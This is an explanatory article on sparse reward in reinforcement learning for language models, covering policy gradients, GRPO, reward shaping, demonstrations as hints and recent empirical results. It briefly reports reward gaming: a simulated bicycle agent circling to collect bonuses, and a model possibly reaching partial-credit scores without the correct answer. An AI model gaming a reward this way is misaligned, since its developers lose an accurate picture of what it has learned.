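# Sparse reward in language generation, and demonstrations as side information

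## What are reward, sparse reward and side information?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a person or another program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method, among others, to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model writes a text, and the reward depends on how good the text is.

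A reward is sparse when nearly every attempt the program currently makes earns zero, which leaves the program very little to learn from. Text is an extreme case, because almost every possible string of words is worthless as a reply to almost any request. A developer can help by supplying a worked example, part of a solution or a piece of advice. Such help counts as side information if it doesn't change what earns reward. The most familiar kind is the demonstration, a recorded example of successful behaviour by a person or another model.

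### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

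In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action, so here the policy is the language model. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete text sampled from the model.

Write x for the prompt and y for an attempt made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last. The policy π gives the whole attempt a probability that is the product of its steps:

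π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The reward R(x, y) usually comes once, after the last token. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible texts y of π(y | x) × R(x, y). If R can only be 0 or 1, that sum is the probability p that a single attempt succeeds.

Writing is easier than most decision problems in one respect, because the next state is predictable. When a model picks the token "Dear", the next state is always the old text plus "Dear", whereas a robot that pushes a cup may not know where the cup will stop. (Models that call outside tools are an exception, since the tool's output also enters the text.) Writing is difficult because there are so many possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, and each further token multiplies the count by 50,000.

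### How a model comes to write an email

Three stages of training matter here. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and the usual format of an email, but it may still follow a request with more requests instead of answering it.

Supervised fine-tuning continues to train the model to predict tokens, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. This raises the probability of those texts and may also raise the probability of similar ones.

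Reinforcement learning does not require example texts. The model writes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The base model is the model before this training begins.

Given the prompt "write an email declining a meeting", a model might sample eight emails. Two decline clearly and politely, while the other six accept, ramble, or reply to a different invitation. A scorer gives 1 to each of the two and 0 to the rest, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives the advantage, which is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The update then shifts the model's parameters to make emails with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The shift follows the sum over emails of A × ∇ log π(y | x), where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter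 space that most increases the log-probability of email y given prompt x.

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token in an email gets the same advantage. A clumsy greeting in a successful email therefore gets as much credit as the sentence that declines. This mostly averages out over many attempts, because clumsy greetings also appear in failed emails. *Einstein World Models* (2026) uses the same kind of step for longer attempts, in which a reasoning model may call a second model for a visual thought experiment before it answers. It converts one reward for the complete record into one advantage relative to the group, from which the reasoning model learns both when to call the second model and how to use the result.

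If all eight emails had failed, every score would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the update would not have changed the model.

The example does not specify who scores the emails. A short program can check the answer to a sum, but it cannot tell a gracious refusal from a rude one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning the reward from the user in such cases. People judge samples of behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Scoring can be a large problem in its own right, but it is separate from the search problem, because even perfect scoring does not help a model that never writes an email worth a point.

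### Rare, delayed and coarse

People use "sparse" to mean more than one thing. 1Cademy's *Sparse Rewards in NLP*, a page of course notes, calls the reward in machine translation sparse because it is delayed until the model has finished the sentence. Google (2019), in a post on agents that follow written instructions, calls a reward sparse when only a few sequences of actions earn it. Google's usage is the one that fits the search problem, and it is useful to distinguish it from two related ideas.

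A reward is delayed if it arrives only after many decisions. It is coarse if it takes very few values, such as 0 and 1. It is rare if the current policy almost never earns it. Outcome rewards for hard tasks are often all three at once, which is probably why the terms run together, but each can occur without the others:

- A rule that gives 1 to any finished email of under 200 words is delayed and coarse, yet a competent model earns the point nearly every time.
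- Suppose the task is to name one token that someone has picked at random from 100,000. The score follows the only decision immediately, so there is no delay, and a uniform guesser still succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.
- A judge who marks mathematical proofs out of a hundred uses a fine scale. While every proof the model writes is worth zero, the fineness makes no difference.

The scoring rule determines how delayed and coarse a reward is, but how rare it is also depends on the policy. For example, if emails are scored 0 or 1 by the same rule, a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random will in practice never score 1, while a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning may do so half the time. A reward is therefore sparse relative to a particular policy. Demonstrations are of interest here because a developer can fix the sparseness by improving the policy, without changing the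 rule.

Delay, coarseness and rarity also call for different remedies. Delay makes it hard to work out which tokens were responsible for the score, and more attempts help with that. Coarseness hides differences between attempts. For example, an email that declines the right meeting on the wrong day gets the same zero as gibberish. A learner can cope with both if half its attempts succeed. Rarity is worse because the sample may contain no success to learn from. Coarseness can also cause rarity, when the rule rewards only complete success and near misses are much more common. A dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, addresses this cause of rarity.

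Google describes a different problem, underspecified reward. In its example, an agent reads an instruction, moves across a map it cannot see, and receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Three of the routes shown reach the goal, but two of those ignore the instruction. The reward is the same for purposeful and accidental success, so a learner that earns it by accident will fail on new instructions. No hint fixes this by itself, because a hint that helps the learner find reward also helps it find accidental successes.

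### Hints that leave the reward alone

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), described the sparse-reward problem in an essay called "Thoughts on reward engineering". It appeared in January 2019 in a series on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Christiano announced it on the 23rd, in *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), for release the next day. The series reprinted some older blog posts, including that one, which dates from May 2016, so the essay's argument may also be older than its forum date.

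The essay concerns an overseer, a person or a team, who has to turn preferences into a reward for a learning agent. Sparse reward is the fifth of six difficulties that Christiano lists. Christiano considers all six relatively straightforward, in the sense that it is fairly clear what the overseer should do about the reward, but allows that the remaining learning tasks may be very hard.

For simplicity, Christiano has the agent take a single action. If the agent is writing an email, that action is the entire email, chosen from all possible strings. There is no delay because the agent makes only one decision, but the sparse-reward problem remains because almost all strings are nonsense and nearly all of them are equally bad.

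The usual response to sparse reward is reward shaping, which *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) traces to animal training and defines as adding supplementary rewards to make a problem easier to learn. These smaller rewards lead the agent step by step towards the behaviour the overseer wants. The survey notes that shaping helps more when an agent is more likely to spend time in pointless parts of its environment. This suggests that shaping would be especially useful for an agent that writes random strings.

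Christiano agrees that the trail matters but objects to building it into the reward. He would leave the problem as stated and treat the extra rewards as a proxy reward, which is a hint about how to solve it. Early in training the learner can mostly optimise the proxy, but the emphasis should shift to the actual reward as training proceeds. His examples of proxies include partial credit for promising behaviour, extra weight on small victories that do not matter in themselves, and artificially high discount rates, which favour quick gains by making distant rewards count for less.

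Let R be 1 if an email clearly declines the meeting and 0 if it does not. Good emails tend to have four features: a greeting, the name of the meeting, a word of thanks and a sign-off. Let the hint H be the fraction of these features that the email contains. The learner optimises (1 − w)R + wH, where w is the weight on the hint. A blunt one-line email that only names the meeting and declines it has R = 1 and H = 0.25. An email that has all four features but never declines has R = 0 and H = 1.

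At w = 0.8, the blunt refusal scores 0.4 and the charming non-answer scores 0.8. At w = 0.2, they score 0.85 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher when w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. An email that did everything would score 1 at any weight, so w affects only the ranking of the imperfect emails the learner writes along the way. If w stays high, the learner can settle on the charming non-answer. Lowering w to zero removes the incentive to stay there, but this works only if the hint has already led the learner to write some emails that really decline. Otherwise, the learner goes back to receiving no reward, as it did before the hint was added.

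Some extra reward terms are part of the goal rather than hints. *Einstein World Models* suggests, as an option, subtracting λM/B from the reward when the reasoning model has called the second model M times against a budget of B. With λ = 0.2 and a budget of ten, a correct answer worth 1 would score 0.9 after five calls and 0.98 after one. If the developer wants fewer calls, that penalty is part of the goal and should stay. But a bonus for greetings, added only so that early emails score something, should be removed by the end of training.

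Christiano also treats demonstrations, the other important kind of hint in the essay, as side information that helps the learner reach high reward. Suppose the overseer supplies one good email declining a meeting. The email is evidence about what earns reward, and a refusal in quite different words can earn just as much. Rewarding similarity to the example would change the problem, because the learner would do best by copying and a better email would lose points for being different.

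Christiano says that changing the reward is the wrong approach "at least conceptually", and he is right to qualify the claim, because while w is high, a learner performs the same arithmetic whether its designer thinks of H as a hint or as a new reward. The two views differ later, in which reward training ends on and which score counts as success. In practice, Rohin Shah wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019), developers must make sure that training finishes on the true reward, not the shaped one.

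The same newsletter describes two game-playing systems that used different hints to overcome hard exploration problems. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota, relied on reward shaping and random variation in the training environment. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated records of human games, so reinforcement learning did not start from a random player. Its developers also used a penalty throughout training to keep some probability on human-like behaviour, because this made unlikely strategies easier to discover. A hint can evidently be useful for longer than a simple fade-out would allow, but the longer it stays in the objective, the harder it is to say that the reward has not changed.

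Christiano applies the same idea to rewards that are too complicated or resource-intensive to compute on every attempt. A simple proxy can serve as a hint, while the learner gets the real evaluation only some of the time. Shah doubted that this would be enough, because a few evaluations may not contain the information needed to determine the true reward. A lack of information about the goal is a different problem from the lack of successful emails.

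Christiano ends the discussion of sparse reward by hoping that learning algorithms will eventually learn for themselves how to use general auxiliary information. In the methods described so far, a designer chooses the proxy, sets its weight and decides when to withdraw it, and demonstrations need a separate procedure. The essay offers no algorithm that would make these choices.

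## How rare is rewarded text, and why does rarity stop learning?

A 1951 experiment quantifies Christiano's remark that almost all strings are nonsense. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon estimated how much information a character of English carries, measured in bits. One bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. If each character were chosen at random from the 26 letters and the space, all equally likely, it would carry log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. A character of English carries much less because a reader can often guess what comes next.

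Shannon therefore showed a person part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had them guess the next character until they got it right. When the person could see the preceding 100 characters, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each character took, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

Shannon acknowledged that his sample was small, but language models give similar results on far more text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the models' entropy estimates lie within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and keep falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a model over 925 stories and got about 3.7 bits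 per token, or roughly one bit per character.

These figures can be turned into a count. A source that carries h bits a character produces about 2^(h × n) different texts of n characters, and all other strings together are too improbable to matter. Take n = 500, the length of a short email:

- There are 27⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁷¹⁶.
- At 1.3 bits a character, about 2⁶⁵⁰ of them resemble English, or 10¹⁹⁶.
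- The fraction that resembles English is therefore about 10⁻⁵²⁰.

That is the generous end of Shannon's range. At 0.6 bits, the fraction is about 10⁻⁶²⁵.

Language models pick tokens instead of letters, so even random choices produce real pieces of words. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which average 4.8 characters each. A 500-character email then takes about 104 tokens, which gives about 10⁵²² possible sequences. The fraction that resembles English rises, but only to about 10⁻³²⁶.

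A great many different emails would decline the meeting, but the 10¹⁹⁶ already includes nearly all of them, along with texts of the same length on other subjects. If the scorer also accepts up to ten wrong characters anywhere in the email, each text gains about 10³⁵ variants, but the fraction is still only about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵.

Shortening the rewarded text raises the chance of a random match more than accepting a wider variety of texts does. But even for the 19-character message "sorry i cannot come", a random string of the same length matches only about once in 10²⁷ attempts. A machine that produced a billion such strings a second would need about 50 billion years on average to produce the message.

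### Where the rarity goes after pretraining

Developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, not from random strings. Pretraining removes nearly all of this rarity because it teaches the model which continuations are likely. In the stories that Zhong and colleagues measured, the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand. Such a model can usually write a passable email.

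Rewarded text is still rare when fluency isn't enough, as with correct proofs, working programs and long tasks. Long tasks are difficult even for a model that is good at each step. If every step must go right and each does so 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, one of 500 steps 0.7%, and one of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs one.)

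*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a paper about starting attempts from part of a worked solution, directly measured how rare correct answers are in mathematics. It tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a training set of problems with checkable answers. In 32 attempts per problem, the model found no correct answer to more than half of the problems.

The model may still have some chance of solving those problems. A problem that it solves 2% of the time has a 52% chance of remaining unsolved after 32 attempts. The attempts were also limited to 16,000 tokens, and Qu and colleagues warn that a short limit can make an easy problem look hard. They allowed 32,000 tokens when they selected hard problems for their own experiments.

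Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, compared three models on one collection of mathematics problems. They counted the problems for which no correct attempt ever appeared, both for the model before reinforcement learning and over a full training run:

| Model | Never solved by the base model | Never solved during standard training |
|---|---|---|
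| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 1.3% |

The problems and the reward are the same in every row, so the differences come from the policy. The last column shows that a policy can learn to solve problems it fails at first. As Qwen3-4B improved on the problems it could already solve, it came to solve nearly all the others. Llama-3.2-3B did not, and it never got a learning signal from two fifths of the problems.

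Models succeed less often on problems chosen for their difficulty. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained in the standard way solved only about 35% of a hard set when allowed 16 attempts at each problem. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) works with a success probability of 6% on GPU kernels, the short programs that run on graphics chips. Most of these measurements come from small models. A stronger model would find many of the same tasks easy, and its rare successes would be on harder ones.

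### A scorer that measured the wrong thing

A low success rate can also result from how answers are scored. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) compared eleven training methods and needed problems that a small vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) could rarely solve. Fu had the model attempt 52,964 visual mathematics problems eight times each. The training reward required the answer in a fixed format, the word "Answer" followed by a colon and the result. By that standard, the model succeeded 3.5% of the time.

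When Fu rescored the same outputs by meaning, the success rate was 43.4%. About two fifths of the apparent failures were correct answers in the wrong format. If Fu had used the strict scorer to select the "hard" problems, the set would have included many that the model could already solve.

For a learner that trains on the strict reward, 3.5% is still the actual success probability. On many of the problems, though, the learner lacks a habit of formatting, which a clearer instruction or a few examples might supply but help with mathematics would not. Fu then selected problems by the semantic score, keeping those that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. On the resulting training set of 20,830 problems, the model was right in 3.6% of attempts, which is close to the earlier 3.5% by coincidence.

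### How a score becomes an update

Even a success probability of 3.6% can nearly stop training. Deriving the update that turns scores into changes in the model helps explain why.

Let J be the expected reward, the sum of π(y | x) × R(x, y) over all texts. Training should move the parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Nobody can add up 10⁷¹⁶ terms, so the learner has to estimate the gradient from a few attempts. The derivation takes four steps:

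1. The reward of a given text does not depend on the model's parameters. Only the probabilities do, so ∇J = Σ R(x, y) × ∇π(y | x).
2. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Therefore ∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x).
3. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x). Each text now has its own probability as its weight, so the sum is an average over texts that the policy writes.
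4. The learner can estimate an average by sampling. It writes G attempts, y₁ to y_G, and computes (1/G) × Σ R(x, yᵢ) × ∇log π(yᵢ | x).

This algorithm, called REINFORCE, is the simplest form of policy gradient. When rewards are 0 or 1, a failed attempt adds nothing to the sum in step 4, so if all G attempts fail, the gradient estimate is zero.

Most methods subtract a baseline b from each reward, as the email example did with the group average. This does not bias the estimate. The probabilities of all texts always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own texts is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant b. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward and use its prediction as b.

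Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, an earlier project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. This makes a critic unnecessary, which is a considerable saving because critics are usually as large as the policy. In return, GRPO often needs many more attempts per prompt, since it can judge an attempt only against others at the same prompt.

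If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Some versions, including the one Qu and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.875 and −0.125. The full objective also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a probability, and usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

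If all eight fail, every numerator is 0, as it was for the emails. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to 0 directly. Conversely, if the advantages are all 0, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards are all the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes both arguments. With rewards of 0 and 1, only a group that contains both successes and failures can produce an update from reward. A group of eight successes doesn't produce one either, but in that case there is little left to learn.

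A method with a critic can learn from failures what to avoid, but ruling out eight wrong proofs gives very little guidance towards a right one. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.1, each failure has an advantage of −0.1, and the update makes that text less probable. The lost probability moves to other texts, nearly all of which are also failures.

Only the part of the update that comes from reward is zero. If the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, the penalty still contributes to the update. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on hard prompts this penalty can make the policy drift or even lose what it had learned. Qu et al. and Liao et al. omit it from their main training runs. Other prompts in the batch may also produce updates, which can raise or lower the chance of success on the hard prompt because all prompts share one set of parameters.

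Liao and colleagues call the stall a finite-sample problem. Expected reward may still have a slope, they point out, even when the sampled estimate is zero. That is correct, but the slope is small too. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply p, and step 3 becomes

∇p = p × (the average of ∇log π over successful texts)

When p is one in a million, the slope is a million times smaller than that average. Even with the exact gradient, a learner would start very slowly unless it took correspondingly larger steps.

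### How often a whole group fails

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Success probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 6% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 3.6% | 86% | 75% | 56% | 31% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
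| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Fu's model (fourth row) succeeds in 3.6% of attempts and trains with groups of four, so about 86% of its groups should contain no success. The GPU kernels of *AMDKernelVault* are in the third row, where 61% of groups of eight receive no reward.

When the success probability p is small, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is roughly G × p. Doubling the number of attempts therefore roughly doubles the share of useful groups, but it also takes twice the compute. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a learner needs about 3/p attempts, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

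A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, at least 80% of groups contain both successes and failures only if the success probability is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

The table uses the same success rate p for every problem, but real problems vary in difficulty. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by computing (1 − p)^G for each prompt and then averaging. The result is always at least as high as (1 − p)^G computed from the average p, because the curve bends upwards. Raising an easy problem's success rate from 30% to 40% only slightly reduces the number of groups without a reward, while lowering a hard problem's rate from 10% to zero increases it much more.

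Suppose a model solves a tenth of the problems in a set 36% of the time and never solves the rest, so its average success probability is 3.6%. With groups of four attempts per problem, the chance that every attempt in a group fails is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.64⁴, or about 92%, compared with 86% if all problems were equally hard. With groups of 32, it is still 90%, compared with 31%. Extra attempts don't help on problems the model never solves, and the average alone isn't enough to tell whether a set contains such problems.

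Fu observed that between 85% and 97% of groups were entirely wrong at the start of training. The low end is close to the 86% in the table, and unequal difficulty is a likely reason the figure was often higher.

A group can be wasted because every answer succeeded, as well as because every answer failed. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 training steps on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, with groups of eight. In 58.8% of the steps, all rewards in the group were the same, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper concludes that the problem persists as the model trains. But the count does not separate the two kinds of group, and a model improving at MATH would produce more groups in which every answer succeeded.

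### One sequence in a haystack

A simple lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this problem, so it is not just a weakness of policy gradients.

Suppose a task has H steps with A possible actions at each, and exactly one of the A^H possible sequences earns a reward. Each sequence is equally likely to be the rewarded one, and the learner gets no feedback along the way about whether its actions so far are correct.

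Suppose only one of the A^H sequences of H steps, with A possible actions at each step, is rewarded. Each failed attempt rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others, so the chance of having found the right one after T attempts is at most T / A^H. A learner that never repeats an attempt needs about half of A^H attempts on average, and no strategy can do better. A learner that guesses uniformly at random needs A^H on average. Ten actions and 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens.

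Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove a result for a harder version of the problem, in which the reward is noisy. The learner starts in a good state, and a single wrong action sends it to a bad state for the rest of the attempt. The two states look identical. At the end, the right sequence of actions earns a reward with probability ½ + ε, and every other sequence earns one with probability ½. This is equivalent to finding the best of A^H slot machines when one pays out slightly more often than the rest, which takes on the order of A^H / ε² attempts.

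Learning can also be slow because the algorithm ignores information that would allow a better search. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) gives the example of a "combination lock", which it traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. The reward comes only after H/2 correct actions in a row. Q-learning keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the learner happens to complete the whole combination, which has a probability of at most A^(−H/2) per attempt. The learner can observe when it has left the correct path, but this form of Q-learning doesn't use that information.

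Writing has some of both problems. A language model has access to all the text it has written so far, but an outcome reward gives it no signal that a particular opening leads to rewarded text.

The lower bound is still too pessimistic for most writing. If M sequences earn a reward instead of one, blind search needs roughly A^H / M attempts. A pretrained model does not search blindly. If it gives rewarded texts a total probability of p, it needs about 1/p attempts for its first success, however many strings there are. Blind search is the case where the policy chooses uniformly, so p = M / A^H. The bound also covers only a single task, and what the model learns from one prompt may carry over to the next.

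*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) accounts for both the base model and learning across prompts. It studies a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response a probability of α, the number of scored attempts needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model is no better than uniform guessing, the number can grow as k^N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the final score can do substantially better. The number of attempts needed therefore depends largely on the base model's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good responses.

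If the learner instead receives a score after every token that indicates whether the text so far is correct, the number of scores it needs grows roughly as N × k. The learner can try tokens in the first position until one passes, keep it, and move on to the second. With ten tokens to choose from and a response of 20 tokens, this takes about 200 scores, whereas outcome rewards could require 10²⁰. But someone or something has to provide the scores, and judging a half-finished proof may require already knowing how the proof ends.

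## Can a learner find reward without being shown how?

A way to score unfinished texts accurately would make the search for reward easy, but such methods are rare. A developer without demonstrations can still give partial credit using a cruder measure, encourage the model to vary its attempts, or add easier problems in the hope that what the model learns from them carries over to harder ones.

### Partial credit that cancels out

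Rewarding partial progress can teach a learner the wrong behavior. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of an agent that rode a simulated bicycle in circles. The agent earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and received no penalty for moving away, so every lap added to its reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. At every step the learner receives the change in potential:

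F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

For a text, the states run from the prompt s₀ to the finished text s_T. With γ = 1, so that delay costs nothing, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain in the sum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks that end, finished states must all have a potential of zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every reply to that prompt loses the same amount, so the best reply is still the best. The argument also works for smaller values of γ, with each bonus discounted.

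Suppose the potential Φ is the fraction of the four email features from Christiano's scheme above that the unfinished email contains. The charming non-answer gains 0.25 for each of the four features and loses 1 when it ends, for a total of 0. The blunt refusal gains 0.25 and then loses it, but keeps the reward of 1 for declining. The refusal therefore always scores higher, so the designer doesn't have to withdraw the potential. With the weighted hint, the non-answer scored higher until the designer reduced the weight.

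Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to milestone bonuses. A learner can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which attempts score higher. A bonus at every step is worse because it can favour long attempts.

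Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on a later proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) prefers to keep it fixed. The sum telescopes only if the number subtracted on leaving a state equals the number added on entering it.

These bonuses are safe because they cancel out, but that also makes them weak. If all eight emails fail, shaping subtracts the same constant from each reward, so GRPO's advantages are still zero. Crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it doesn't solve this. From any token onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s), where s is the text before that token, so the sum doesn't depend on which token the model picks. A learner can benefit only if it responds to a bonus before later ones cancel it, as Q-learning does when it updates an estimate after each step.

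Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner shaped by a potential Φ makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. A potential is therefore a first guess at each state's value. If the estimates start too low, reaching the goal can take exponential time, as with the combination lock. When actions have predictable results, as they do in writing, optimistic initial estimates reduce this to time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But the states in writing are all possible texts, so even time polynomial in their number is far too long.

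The ideal potential would be the chance of success from each unfinished text. A model that has never succeeded can't estimate this from its own attempts. *Length Value Model* proposes an easily learned potential based on how much text is still to come, but length is only weakly related to whether a proof is correct.

A developer can instead use a rougher scoring rule and accept the risk. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) scored replies against checklists of requirements, which raised results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. They note that averaging many small judgements makes the score less noisy, but partial credit can also reward incomplete replies.

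### A film quote and a counting problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested partial credit while controlling how rare success was at the start. Their first task was to produce one film quote exactly, a line of 14 words that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They prepared three versions of each model:

- **Base** is the unmodified model.
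- **SFT+** had extra training on film quotes, with the target making up a fifth of the examples.
- **SFT−** had training that lowered the probability of the target to nearly zero.

The sparse reward was 1 for a text that contained the quote and 0 otherwise. A penalty for extra words could reduce the 1 to no less than 0.5. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quote before and after training with this reward:

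| Model | SFT+ | Base | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

A model's starting success rate mattered more than its size. The largest model produced the quote only after seeing it in fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. The base Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose about twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run, though Clay and colleagues count it as a failure.

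The dense reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the attempt into the quote, and n is the length of the longer of the two. With this reward, the base Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and the base Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The base Qwen3-8B and all the SFT− models stayed at zero.

Dense reward did worse in one case. The SFT+ version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quote less often after training on edit distance than after training on the sparse reward. The quote has 68 characters, so a copy with one wrong letter scores 0.985. Correcting that letter gains only 0.015 under edit distance, compared with a full point under the sparse reward.

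The second task, from the American mathematics competition AIME, was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so every solution lies on one of two lines. One line contains 51 pairs and the other 67. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and a solver who forgets the overlap gets 118.

For the dense reward, a second language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to removing the overlap. They were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later ones paid more so that the learner would have a reason to continue instead of stopping halfway. The correct answer earned 1 and 118 earned 0.6, with deductions for going in circles or leaving out the final answer. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its success in 128 attempts:

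| Training | SFT+ | Base | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The base model did better with dense reward than SFT+, which had been trained on a solution to the problem. According to Clay and colleagues, the base model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one SFT+ was trained on. They trained and tested on the same problem, though, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at other problems.

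Neither reward restored correct answers to the SFT− model. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, which Clay and colleagues interpret as relearning the intermediate steps. But the answer 118 also earns 0.6, as does reaching all five milestones without the right answer. The model may have found the highest score available without writing the correct answer, 117.

Clay and colleagues conclude that an accurate dense reward can teach a model behaviour it had almost no chance of producing. But the base models that improved started with success rates between about 0.3% and 4%, and every model that started at zero still had no exact successes at the end. Both dense rewards also required the answer in advance. One measured edit distance to a known quote and the other used milestones from a known solution, so the designers had in effect put a demonstration into the reward.

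### Four methods that stayed at zero
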